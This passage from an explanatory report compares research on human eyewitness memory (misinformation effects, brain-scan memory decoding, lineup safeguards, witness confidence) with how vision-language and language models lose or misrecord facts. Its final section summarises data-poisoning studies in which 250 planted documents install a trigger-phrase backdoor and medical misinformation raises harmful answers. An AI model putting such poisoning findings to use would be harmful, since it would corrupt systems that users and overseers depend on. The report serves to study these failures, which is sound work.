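As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 people in the control group remember the hammer and half of the other 60 guess correctly, so 70 answer correctly. Suppose also that another 100 people are misled without any harm to their memories. Of the 60 who do not remember the hammer, 30 recall reading about a screwdriver and choose it, while the other 30 guess. On the standard test, only 40 + 15 = 55 people are right, so the misinformation would seem to have damaged 15 memories. On the modified test nobody can choose the screwdriver, so all 60 must guess, and the score returns to 70. But if the misinformation had erased the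 memory of the hammer for 20 of the 40 who had it, 20 people would remember and half of the other 80 would guess correctly, giving a modified test score of 60.

On the standard test, McCloskey and Zaragoza's misled participants scored 37% and the controls 72%. On the modified test, the misled groups averaged about 72% across six experiments and the control groups about 75%, and the difference was not significant in any single experiment. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that nobody had yet produced evidence of damage to the original memory.

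Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The fate of memory*, replied that the test might be too insensitive to detect a small effect. This objection is fair, because someone who no longer remembers the hammer still has an even chance of guessing it, so the test can detect only half of any memory loss.

Belli (1989) used another design that asked about one tool at a time. Participants said yes or no to "hammer" and to a tool that had never come up. Someone who has forgotten the hammer and accepts the screwdriver should say no to both. That person loses a possible correct answer about the hammer but gains one about the new tool, so if misinformation had no other effect, the losses and gains would balance. Belli found that the losses were larger, and took the excess as evidence that misinformation interferes with the original memory. But participants who remember both tools and trust the text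 could also produce this excess. They would say no to "hammer" too, but gain nothing on the new tool, which they would have rejected anyway.

Tversky and Tuchin (1989) also used yes-no questions in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*. They favoured interference or loss of access over erasure, but couldn't rule out some overwriting. McCloskey and Zaragoza held to their position.

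The best summary of the numbers is a meta-analysis by Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*. It combined 44 usable comparisons from the modified test, only 14 of which had been significant on their own, which explains why the dispute lasted. Overall, the misled groups scored 71.7% and the controls 75.8%, a gap too consistent to attribute to chance. If everyone either remembers the original or guesses, about 43% of misled people remembered it, against 52% of the controls. By this rough estimate, misinformation made the original inaccessible to about one in six of the people who would otherwise have remembered it, while the rest still had the record, whatever they might have answered on a standard test.

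The true figure could be lower, since Payne and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have left odd or negative results unpublished. The gap also varied widely between experiments. It was larger when the controls remembered well, which makes sense because misinformation can't damage a memory that people never formed. Among experiments with a delay of a day or more, some found gaps of 16 to 18 points and others found none.

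I would not read the remaining gap between misled people and people who were never misled as proof that the original memory was erased. Payne and colleagues count a memory as impaired if it has changed or if the person can no longer get at it, and the modified test cannot distinguish the two. The test can show whether the original memory still guides choices. The researcher leaves out the planted answer, offers the original against a new alternative, and compares the two groups. If both groups choose the original equally often, the planted answer was only masking it.

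The same choice would be informative for a model that answers 1931. A tester could ask it to choose between 1913 and 1922, then compare its answers with those of a similar model that had never read the copied websites. But the tester has to know that 1913 is the right year to include it, so the method can only show what happened to facts that are already known.

### Reading recognition from brain scans

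Behavioural tests infer the record from people's choices. Researchers can look for it more directly with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010) is the study most relevant to truth probes because it separated what a person believed from what had happened.

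Sixteen people studied 210 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, they lay in a scanner and saw 400 faces, half of them old and half new. For each face they chose one of five answers, ranging from recollecting the face in context to being highly confident that it was new. They were right about 71% of the time, which left many errors to examine. The researchers then trained classifiers on the pattern of activity that each face evoked across about 23,000 small volumes of the brain. They used a form of logistic regression similar to the method behind many probes. By choosing which trials to compare, they could vary whether a face felt familiar while holding constant whether it was actually old, or the reverse.

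| Trials the classifier had to tell apart | What differed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Old faces called "old" and new faces called "new" | Feeling and fact | 0.83 |
| Old faces called "old" and old faces called "new" | Feeling only | 0.75 |
| New faces called "old" and new faces called "new" | Feeling only | 0.70 |
| Old and new faces, all called "old" with low confidence | Fact only | 0.59 |
| Old and new faces, all called "new" with low confidence | Fact only | 0.51 |

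The other rows show that the classifier's success in the first row came mostly from detecting whether people believed they had seen a face before, not whether they actually had. When people wrongly felt that they knew a face, the classifier tended to label it as one they had seen.

The table somewhat overstates the gap between the tests of feeling and the tests of fact in its last two rows. People made too few confident errors to analyze, so the tests of fact rely on hesitant answers, where any signal is probably weaker. When Rissman and colleagues restricted the tests of feeling to hesitant answers as well, those scores fell to 0.67 and 0.66, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They also suspected that the 0.59 might reflect slight differences in how familiar the faces felt rather than any trace of having seen them.

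A second experiment, with seven new participants, tested whether the brain registers a previously seen face when the person isn't trying to remember it. During the first half of the scan, participants judged only whether each face was male or female. The classifier scored 0.56 at separating previously seen faces from new ones, which was not reliably better than chance. It scored 0.71 once the same participants started making memory judgements.

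### Where traces of the event have turned up

Other experiments have found differences between true and false memories. In *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories* (Slotnick and Schacter, 2004), twelve students studied abstract shapes and later judged old shapes, similar new shapes and unrelated new shapes in a scanner. They called 64% of the old shapes "old", but also 56% of the similar new ones. Later visual areas responded similarly during both kinds of "old" answer, but early visual areas, which handle basic features of an image, were more active when the shape really was old.

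Those early areas were also active when students looked at an old shape and called it new. Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the signal was largely unconscious, a form of *priming*, in which the brain processes something differently because it has met it before. If they are right, the students' brains held evidence that the shape was old, but this evidence did not affect what the students believed. An overseer would hope to find this kind of trace in a mistaken model. A follow-up with twelve more people again found early visual activity for old shapes whether or not people recognised them, but it included no similar shapes, so it did not repeat the comparison between true and false recognition.

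The signal appears when someone sees the same shape again, so experimenters can use it only if they already have the right shape to show. Whether it appears also depends on the kind of error. Garoff-Eaton, Slotnick and Schacter (2006), in *Not All False Memories Are Created Equal*, found similar brain activity for true recognition and for false recognition of related shapes, while false recognition of unrelated shapes involved language regions. Errors about related shapes were therefore harder to distinguish from true recognition by brain activity.

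Kim and Cabeza looked only at answers that people gave with high confidence. They found that regions in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, were more active for true recognition, and a network of frontal and parietal regions was more active for false recognition (reproduced in Bownds, 2007, *Distinguishing true versus illusory memories with brain imaging*). This is encouraging because confident errors do the most harm in court. But *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (Rissman and Murphy, 2024) reports that studies in the wider literature commonly find large overlaps between true and false memories and disagree about where the differences lie.

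One reason may be that some of these signals track where a memory came from. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes a misinformation experiment in which true memories of things people had seen were associated with more activity in early visual cortex, while memories of the misinformation were associated with activity in auditory cortex. This difference would identify the false memories only because the accurate information came in pictures. If a witness misperceived a car's colour and then heard the correct colour from a friend, the same signal would wrongly mark the visual memory as the true one.

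Okado and Stark (2005) scanned people as they watched an event and again as they watched a second version with altered details. Activity in the left hippocampus and the neighbouring perirhinal cortex predicted which version people would later choose. Parts of this region had been more active during the original event when people later chose the true detail, and the tail of the left hippocampus had been more active during the second version when they chose the false one. *Mismaking Memories* reports that electrical activity while people studied word lists also distinguished words that later led to false memories from words that did not. Both results place part of the error at encoding, but neither would help a detective, who has no recording of the witness's brain activity from that time.

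Shao and colleagues used brain scans to address the old dispute over whether misinformation overwrites the original memory. In their second experiment, they scanned 57 people during all three stages: the event, the misinformation and the test. They then compared patterns of activity in the hippocampus across the stages. If the original record had never formed, or had vanished early, its pattern should not reappear. If the misinformation had overwritten it, the original pattern should reappear while people read the misleading text but not at the test. If both records survived, both patterns should be present at the test. For false memories, the researchers found both patterns at the test, and they concluded that the original and planted details coexist and compete.

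This agrees with most of the evidence from the modified test, but the measurement is less specific than the conclusion. It tested whether activity for a given scene, such as a man taking a candy box, matched activity for the same scene better than activity for other scenes in the story. A person who remembers the man and the box but has forgotten that the box was blue could produce that match. Also, when people remembered the detail correctly, the hippocampus showed no reliable match between the event and the test, so a tester could hardly use the match to identify true memories.

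The same laboratory has since addressed the first problem. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, made two versions of each event, so that one person saw a man hide behind a lamp post and another saw him hide behind a tree. They looked for brain activity that was more alike between people who had seen the same detail. In a group of 43 who recalled the events freely before and after misinformation, people who shared a true memory had shown similar detail-specific activity in the inferior parietal lobe while watching the event. People who shared a false memory had shown it in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex while reading the misinformation. This is better evidence that the brain carries the disputed detail itself, but it comes from comparing many pairs of people, using scans taken as they first saw or read each detail.

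### The concealed information test

Investigators usually just want to know whether a suspect recognises a detail that only the culprit should know. The *concealed information test* looks for this recognition, whereas lie detection looks for the strain of giving a false answer. The test works whether or not the suspect says anything untrue.

Rissman and Murphy describe the common version, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The examiner shows three sorts of item. *Probes* are details of the crime, such as the stolen ring. *Irrelevants* are similar things with no connection to the crime, such as a watch or a bracelet, and they make up most of the series. *Targets* are items that everyone is told to look for, which confirm that the equipment works and the person is paying attention. A rare and meaningful item evokes a rise in voltage, the *P300*, between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds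 after it appears. The probe should evoke a P300 like a target's in someone who knows about the ring, and a response like an irrelevant's in someone who doesn't.

One response is too noisy to use alone, so the examiner averages many. A computer then draws repeated random samples from the trials and counts how often the average response to the probe is larger than the average response to the irrelevant items. If it is larger in at least 90% of samples, for example, the examiner concludes that the person has the knowledge. In mock-crime experiments, this method often classifies more than 85% of people correctly. Older versions based on sweating, breathing and heart rate classify 80% to 90% correctly. In a more realistic experiment, Meixner and Rosenfeld had people wear a camera for a day and tested them the next day on their own activities. Twelve people saw probes drawn from their own day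 and 12 saw only irrelevant items, and the test classified all 24 correctly.

These figures depend on conditions that experimenters can arrange but detectives often cannot. The examiner must know the right detail, and the culprit must have encoded it. Rissman and Murphy imagine a burglar who sweeps valuables into a bag in the dark without looking at them. Shown the stolen ring later, this burglar may have no response to it, and the test will classify a guilty person as ignorant. Similarly, an innocent suspect may not respond to photographs of the place named in an alibi if the suspect never took in what it looked like. Drink, darkness and stress all make such failures to encode more likely, and nobody has established how often they happen. Encouragingly, students who "stole" an exam paper were as easy to detect a month later as on the same day. But the exam was the focus of the exercise,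 and a real culprit may have paid far less attention to the details that only a culprit could know.

The test also fails if innocent people have learned the detail. Winograd and Rosenfeld told some participants to steal a "ring" but had them stop before the theft. The test could barely distinguish these people from the thieves. Peth and colleagues found that brain scans revealed who knew the details of a mock crime, but not whether they had committed it, planned it or read about it. This suggests that a witness who had picked up a false detail from a newspaper would also respond to it as familiar.

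An Iowa court heard evidence of this sort in 2001. Terry Harrington had been convicted of a murder committed 23 years earlier, and a test by Lawrence Farwell suggested that he did not recognise features of the crime but did recognise details of his alibi. A district judge admitted the evidence. The appeal court freed Harrington without relying on it, after a key eyewitness took back his testimony. After so many years, a missing response could mean that Harrington was never there, that he had not noticed those features, or that he had forgotten them.

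### From group averages to one memory

A court has to judge one witness's memory of one event, but most of these results are differences between averages, which can be reliable and still be a poor guide to a single memory. The AUROC of 0.59 that Rissman and colleagues obtained for faces called "old" was very unlikely to be a fluke across participants. But if the classifier's scores for old and new faces follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are only about a third of a standard deviation apart. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the best possible cut-off would then sort about 56% of them correctly. The same calculation for the AUROC of 0.83 gives 75%, close to the 76% that they measured.

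Their second experiment gives an even clearer example. While people judged whether faces were male or female, some visual regions responded less, on average, to faces they had seen before, so the brain had registered the repetition. But the classifier could not use this difference to tell whether a particular face was old, presumably because the effect was too small and varied too much from face to face.

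Memories from ordinary life may be easier to read than memories of strangers' faces. Rissman and another team had people wear cameras for three weeks, then showed them photographs from their own lives and from other people's. A classifier was right 91% of the time when distinguishing events that people correctly recognised from events that they correctly rejected. The participants made too few false recognitions for the researchers to test whether the classifier would have caught them. Vivid, long-held false memories of the kind that might lead to someone's conviction remain largely untested.

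Accuracy also depends on cooperation. When Uncapher and colleagues asked people to disguise their recognition by concentrating on unfamiliar features of faces they knew and thinking of acquaintances when they saw new ones, accuracy fell to chance. The faces were only weakly memorable, and the P300 test has held up better against such countermeasures, detecting over 80% of "guilty" participants in one experiment. But most of the work on that test comes from two research groups, and Rissman and Murphy knew of only one independent attempt to replicate its improved version. That attempt largely reproduced the main findings but found some vulnerability to countermeasures.

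Rissman and Murphy doubt that better scanners will solve the central problem. People seem to remember by retrieving fragments and filling in the rest with whatever is plausible. If so, true memories are partly constructed and false ones may contain real fragments, and even a perfect scan of the process might not show which parts were invented.

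## What police lineups and interviews show about safeguards

Police officers cannot see which parts of a witness's memory are accurate. They do control how they question the witness, whose photographs they show and what they say afterwards. In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the causes of eyewitness error along this line. *Estimator variables* are conditions that the justice system cannot control, such as the light, the distance, how long the witness had to look, and whether the culprit held a weapon. *System variables* are procedures that it does control, such as the choice of photographs in a lineup and the instructions that go with them. (The delay before the first lineup usually counts as an estimator variable, although police can sometimes shorten it.)

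Police can prevent some errors by using procedures that avoid contaminating a witness's memory and make it harder for a guess to pass as recognition. Estimator variables, such as how dark the street was, can't be changed afterward, so they only help a court decide how far to trust the witness.

### What wrongful convictions show

Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) report in *Convicting with confidence?* that witnesses identified the wrong person in 190 (76%) of the first 250 US cases in which DNA tests cleared a convicted person. This percentage does not measure how often witnesses make mistakes in general, because the count includes only wrongful convictions and so leaves out witnesses who identified the right person. There is also no database that records how many trials depend on eyewitnesses.

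The percentage also depends on the type of crime. DNA tests are especially useful in sexual assaults by strangers, where the victim has often identified someone. The share is much lower in the National Registry of Exonerations, which includes cases without DNA evidence. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* reports that, as of May 2025, 995 of the registry's 3,676 exonerations (27%) involved a mistaken identification.

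Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of the 190 cases, and these are more useful for showing how the mistakes developed. Nearly all the witnesses were highly confident in court. But in 34 cases they testified that they had been unsure at first, and in 64 they had initially picked someone else or no one.

### Guesses in real lineups

A typical American photo lineup contains one suspect and five *fillers*, similar-looking people whom the police know to be innocent. If a witness picks a filler, the police know immediately that the witness is wrong. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* cites a field study of 1,039 lineups in which about 40% of identifications were of fillers. In a 2013 study with robbery detectives in Houston, witnesses viewed 348 lineups and picked the suspect 114 times and a filler 104 times.

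Fillers also help researchers estimate how often witnesses pick innocent suspects, which police cannot observe directly. The witness has never seen the fillers or an innocent suspect before, so in a fair lineup the five fillers together should attract about five times as many mistaken picks as the suspect. Houston witnesses who called themselves "positive" picked fillers 17 times and suspects roughly 70 times. The 17 filler picks suggest that about three of those suspects were innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, use this rough calculation to estimate that about 96% of the confident identifications of suspects were correct.

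The calculation fails if innocent suspects stood out. The researchers tested 30 of the lineups by giving the witness's description to people who had not seen the crime. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Critics replied that a suspect can stand out in ways this test misses, for example if the witness has already found the suspect's photograph on social media. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, refitted their statistical model to allow for such a bias and found no sign of one. This is reassuring about the Houston lineups as a group, but any particular lineup could still have been biased.

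The Houston study also compared two ways of showing the photographs. In the 1980s, researchers proposed *sequential* lineups, which show one face at a time, because they worried that witnesses who see all the faces together will just choose the closest match. Houston witnesses who saw all the faces at once picked 68 suspects and 48 fillers in 187 lineups. Those who saw them one by one picked 46 suspects and 56 fillers in 161. Nobody knows which of these suspects were guilty. In an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 participants, where the researchers knew who the culprit was, people identified the culprit 64% of the time when shown all the faces together and 56% of the time in sequential lineups. The estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect was about 7% either way.

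Experts still disagree about the two formats, and police practice has not followed the newer results. In a recent national survey published by the National Institute of Justice, 61% of American agencies used sequential presentation and 24% used simultaneous.

### How a procedure can change the witness

Before Ronald Cotton's 1985 trial for rape, the victim, Jennifer Thompson, studied a set of photographs for nearly five minutes, picked Cotton's, and said, "I think this is the guy." Everyone in the photographs was a suspect, so any choice would have incriminated somebody, and the real attacker was not among them. The police then gave her encouraging feedback. By the trial she was certain, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked out his photograph.

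Wells and Bradfield studied in 1998 how feedback changes the confidence that eyewitnesses remember having. In experiments of this kind, people watch a staged crime and identify the wrong person. The experimenter tells some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect," and later asks how confident they were *at the time* of the identification. A 2014 meta-analysis found that such a comment raised reported confidence by about one standard deviation, which places the average witness who heard it above roughly 84% of those who didn't. The comment has a smaller effect on witnesses who were right, so it narrows the gap in confidence that might have helped a jury distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Witnesses who denied that the comment had influenced them were affected as much as those who admitted it.

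Feedback also leads witnesses to report that they had a better view and paid closer attention. Courts rely on these reports to assess the estimator variables, which police don't control, so one careless remark can distort that evidence.

A lineup can contaminate a memory even if the officer says nothing. In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) explain that witnesses remember the faces they see in a lineup, including the suspect's. If police show a witness the same suspect again a week later, the face will be familiar, and the witness may mistake this familiarity for a memory of the crime. Thompson later viewed a live lineup in which Cotton was the only person she had also seen in the photographs. In the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*, Wixted says that "once a memory is contaminated, there is no way to decontaminate it."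 A second identification, including one made in court, therefore adds little independent evidence to the first.

### The 2020 recommendations

In 1998 Wells, Small and colleagues wrote an influential set of guidelines for lineups. Wells and five other senior researchers updated four of them in 2020 and added five more. The evidence for the nine recommendations varies in strength:

1. **Interview the witness before any lineup.** An early record of the description and the viewing conditions gives a court something to compare with later testimony. The support is good but indirect, and comes partly from the feedback experiments.
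2. **Have evidence against a suspect before holding a lineup.** When fewer suspects are guilty, a larger share of the people whom witnesses identify will be innocent. This follows from probability theory. In one experiment, hesitant identifications would be about 90% accurate if 70% of lineups contained the culprit, but only 63% accurate if 35% did, which is the estimated figure for Houston.
3. **Choose fillers so that the suspect does not stand out.** Direct experiments support this strongly. When only the suspect had the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye, confident identifications of suspects were about 66% accurate, compared with 86% in fair lineups.
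4. **Warn the witness that the culprit may be absent.** Without a warning, witnesses may think they have failed unless they choose someone. Research supports the warning, but an earlier hint that the culprit will be there largely cancels its effect.
5. **Use an officer who does not know which person is the suspect.** In an experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, witnesses were more confident in a wrong choice when it matched the lineup administrator's expectation, even though the administrators had instructions to follow a script.
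6. **Record the witness's confidence immediately.** Later events can inflate it. The feedback studies provide strong support.
7. **Film the whole procedure.** This rests more on common sense than on experiments. Only four of Garrett's 161 cases had a full recording of the identification, so in most of them nobody can now check what the officer said.
8. **Do not repeat the test with the same witness and suspect.** Basic memory research and case histories such as Thompson's support this.
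9. **Avoid showups where possible.** A *showup* presents the suspect alone, so there are no fillers to reveal a guess. Confident identifications are about 80% accurate in showups, compared with about 95% in good lineups.

Police do not always follow this advice. In the national survey, 72% of agencies recorded confidence at showups, down from 85% in 2013.

### How far to trust a confident witness

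Several American courts have told juries to give little or no weight to a witness's confidence. Earlier research seemed to justify this, because it often found a correlation below 0.3 between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells argue that courts instead need to know how often the suspect is guilty when a witness picks the *suspect* with a given level of confidence.

In 15 pooled experiments that used fair lineups and measured confidence within five minutes, when witnesses were 90% to 100% confident, the suspect they picked was the culprit 97.1% of the time. At 0% to 20% confidence, the figure was 63.7%. In most of these experiments, half the lineups contained the culprit, so picking suspects at random would have been right about 50% of the time.

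Wixted and Wells apply this result only to the first test of an uncontaminated memory. The lineup must be fair and contain only one suspect, and the officer running it must not know who the suspect is. The witness must be told that the culprit may be absent, and someone must record the witness's confidence immediately. If police break these rules, high confidence may be a poor sign of accuracy, but Wixted and Wells regard low initial confidence as a warning sign under any procedure.

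Berkowitz and colleagues agree about low confidence but think that some researchers have overstated how reliable high confidence is. Some had claimed that no witness in the DNA cases made a confident mistake on the first test. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that the evidence is mostly what witnesses remembered at trial, often years later. Lawyers also had more reason to bring up an early hesitation or the choice of a filler, since these needed explaining. Wixted has since led a larger analysis, described in BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*. Of more than 900 exonerations that involved misidentification in court, 208 included some report of the first test, and in 18 of these the witness had confidently picked the wrong person. These cases cannot show how often witnesses make confident errors on the first test.

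A witness can also come to the first official test with a contaminated memory, so even a perfectly run lineup can lead police to the wrong man. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who sees a man's photograph in a newspaper story about an assault, mistakenly decides that he is also the customer who punched the clerk, and then confidently picks him out of a lineup.

The hardest disagreement is about whether witnesses who encoded an event poorly realise how little they saw. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, participants watched the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% confidently identified a suspect. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, but 89% of those identifications were correct. Wixted and Mickes conclude that most people sense when their memory is poor and become more cautious.

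Other experiments are less encouraging. Lockamyeir and colleagues tested 1,194 people at a simulated distance of 20 metres. Only 19 confidently identified a suspect, and about 63% of those identifications were correct. Wixted and Mickes reply that a few careless participants could have had a large effect on such a small group. Davis and Peterson (2022), in *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship for long, but not moderate distances*, avoided this problem by having each participant study 30 faces, half of them blurred to imitate distance. Blurring equivalent to about 43 feet harmed memory, but only blurring equivalent to about 172 feet weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. A December 2025 study, *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, varied how long children and adults could look and found that high confidence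 did not predict accuracy.

The high accuracy figures also depend partly on the fillers. At 210 feet in the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, almost half of all confident identifications were of fillers. The lineup exposed most of the confident witnesses' mistakes because five of the six faces belonged to people known to be innocent. The 89% figure therefore measures the witness and the lineup together. There are no fillers to expose a mistake when a witness confidently recalls the colour of a car or a model answers an open question.

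Even so, the two sides have moved closer. In a 2024 survey led by Travis Seale-Carlisle, *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, 90% of experts agreed that a witness's confidence can be informative if police follow best practice and ask for it immediately. *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging consensus that the value of confidence depends on how police chose the suspect and ran the test. Ryan Fitzgerald, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier questioned whether the Houston lineups were fair.

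### What better interviews can recover

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the *cognitive interview* in the 1980s to help witnesses retrieve details they have stored but cannot easily recall. The interviewer asks the witness to imagine being back at the scene, to report everything however trivial it seems, and to go through the events in a different order or from another person's viewpoint.

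A 2010 meta-analysis by Memon, Meissner and Fraser covered 25 years of research on the cognitive interview and found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. A hypothetical witness who gives 10 correct details and two false ones in an ordinary interview might give 15 and three in a cognitive interview. The proportion of correct details would still be 83%, but the police would have five more useful facts and one more false lead, with nothing to distinguish the false lead from the rest. Wen recommends the method for police work in *Reconstructive Memory and Eyewitness Error*, and the trade seems reasonable if detectives can check what they hear.

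Questioning witnesses early also helps. Binghamton University's *Persistence of memory* describes a study in which students watched a video of a purse-snatching. One group answered questions immediately and again 48 hours later, while the other answered only after 48 hours. The students who answered early were more accurate and forgot less over the two days.

This is consistent with the rule against repeated lineups because the two kinds of test affect memory differently. An early interview can strengthen what the witness already remembers, provided the questions do not suggest answers. A lineup shows the witness a suspect's face, which the witness may never have seen before. However, a witness who gets a detail wrong in an early interview may rehearse the mistake.

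### When the witness never saw the face

In 15 of the 161 trials that Garrett studied, witnesses said they had never seen the culprit's face. The defendants were innocent, and the juries convicted them anyway.

Nobody has found a procedure that lets a witness who saw the culprit poorly recognise them. Researchers often measure recognition with a score called d′, which is zero when people cannot distinguish a face they have seen from a new one. In the experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, d′ fell from 1.58 at three metres to 0.29 at 20 metres with the same kind of lineup test. Davis and Peterson tested a warning meant to reduce overconfidence. For heavily blurred faces, d′ was 0.41 with the warning and 0.32 without it, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for clear faces.

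A good lineup can still make it easier for this witness to pick nobody, and a good interviewer can record "I didn't see his face" before anyone suggests a suspect. The police then have to identify the culprit from other evidence, such as fingerprints or camera footage.

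## How facts are lost or falsified on the way into a model

Researchers can keep the picture or training text that went into a model and compare it with what the model represents afterwards. A model can lose a fact or record it wrongly during training, or later, when it processes a picture or document to answer a question.

### Pictures with nearly the same vector

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. In the usual design, an *image encoder* turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a small network called a projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Many open models use an encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" fits whichever way the dog faces, so this training does little to make the encoder record the direction.

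In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses. They kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures alone. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For 150 of these pairs they wrote 300 easy questions, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both pictures, so guessing would score 25% on average. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini, two of the leading models of the time, scored above 25%. Two open models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

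This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the encoder loses the details. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ by about 32% of that length, which is more than enough to store a dog's direction. Whether that difference is usable depends on the language model that receives the vectors.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested the reader separately. In one of their tasks, a dot marks a point in one photograph, and the model must say which of four dots marks the same point in another photograph of the scene. The researchers first skipped the language model. They took the encoder's vectors at the five dots and picked the candidate most similar to the original. Then they connected the same encoder, unchanged, to a language model and asked the question in words. They also asked it with a blank image. These are their results for DINOv2:

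| Task | Direct reading of the encoder | Whole model | Whole model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Same point in two photographs | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Same part of two different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Same artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |

On two of the tasks, the whole model did worse with the picture than without it. The researchers repeated the direct readings at each stage of the projector and the language model, and found that the visual information mostly survived, although some of it dropped sharply in the final layer. The model had taken in the detail but failed to use it, which this report counts as a withheld truth, although no motive was involved.

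The two studies tested different details, so both could be right about their own cases. Someone who wants to know which failure has occurred in a particular model can combine their methods:

1. Ask the question with the real picture and again with a blank one. If the scores are similar, the picture is hardly affecting the answers.
2. Try to read the answer directly from the encoder's output. If this works on new pictures, the encoder recorded the detail and the fault lies further on.
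3. Repeat the reading layer by layer to find where the detail disappears, if it does.
4. If the reading fails at the encoder, try a more flexible reader and then a different encoder. If only the second encoder's output gives the answer, the first one probably lost it.

The repair depends on which part of the model loses the information. When Fu and colleagues tuned each part separately on 5,000 examples per task, tuning the language model usually helped most. *DepthLM*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that fine-tuning on ordinary text answers enabled vision-language models to estimate distance about as well as pure vision models. Tong and colleagues worked on the encoder instead and found that mixing in vectors from DINOv2 improved answers about visual details.

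A capable language model can sometimes make up for a weak encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that when the encoder was prevented from fully combining information across the picture, the language model could do much of the combining itself. But it can only combine information that the encoder has kept. In one model that Fu and colleagues tested, the language part could not make up for encoder vectors that were inadequate for a task.

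### Learning a fact from text

During training, a language model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. A page stating that a town's bridge opened in 1913 makes "1913" a little more likely after those words. The effect of a single mention may almost disappear after billions of later adjustments. Repeating the fact helps, and so does varying the wording. A model trained on only one sentence about the bridge may learn to complete that sentence without being able to answer a question about the bridge. The model is more likely to learn the fact if other pages word it differently, for example by mentioning "the 1913 bridge" or saying that it opened the year before the First World War.

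A model can even learn something its training data never states. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models inferred a hidden value from hints scattered through that data.

Still, models fail to recall many facts. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with seven to eight billion weights on people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia, which is part of many training collections. The models recalled roughly half. Some of the other half may be missing from the weights, but a failed recall test can't establish that, because recall also depends on the cue. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that vision-language models recalled only half as much about a subject from its picture as from its name, even though the facts were in the weights.

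A model also learns which words tend to occur together, and a strong association can take the place of a fact. Suppose two pages give the bridge's opening date, but hundreds mention the town alongside 1931, the year of a disastrous fire. A model that learned the association better than the date may answer 1931 when asked when the bridge opened, although nobody wrote that it opened then.

Optical illusions show the same thing with pictures. In a famous one, two lines of equal length look unequal, and many web pages explain that they are equal. If someone edits the picture so that one line really is longer, a model that relies on those pages will still call them equal. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic illusions in ways that should have reversed the answer, and found that many models kept giving the old one. The study attributes this to several causes, including remembered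 language patterns and low image resolution, so not every unchanged answer is a case of association.

### False and one-sided text

Models can learn errors that nobody planted, but researchers have also measured how little planted text it takes to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, but this did not weaken the effect.

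That experiment planted a behaviour rather than a false belief. Ordinary text almost never contains the special phrase, so nothing in the clean data counteracts the planted documents. Millions of correct pages would contradict a false claim about the capital of France, but perhaps only two would contradict a false date for a small bridge. The number 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many pages it takes to falsify a fact, though obscure facts are probably much easier to falsify than famous ones.

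Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested a case closer to false facts by replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. Comparing the answers with a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful ones. These results cover only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the models had come to represent the false claims as true.

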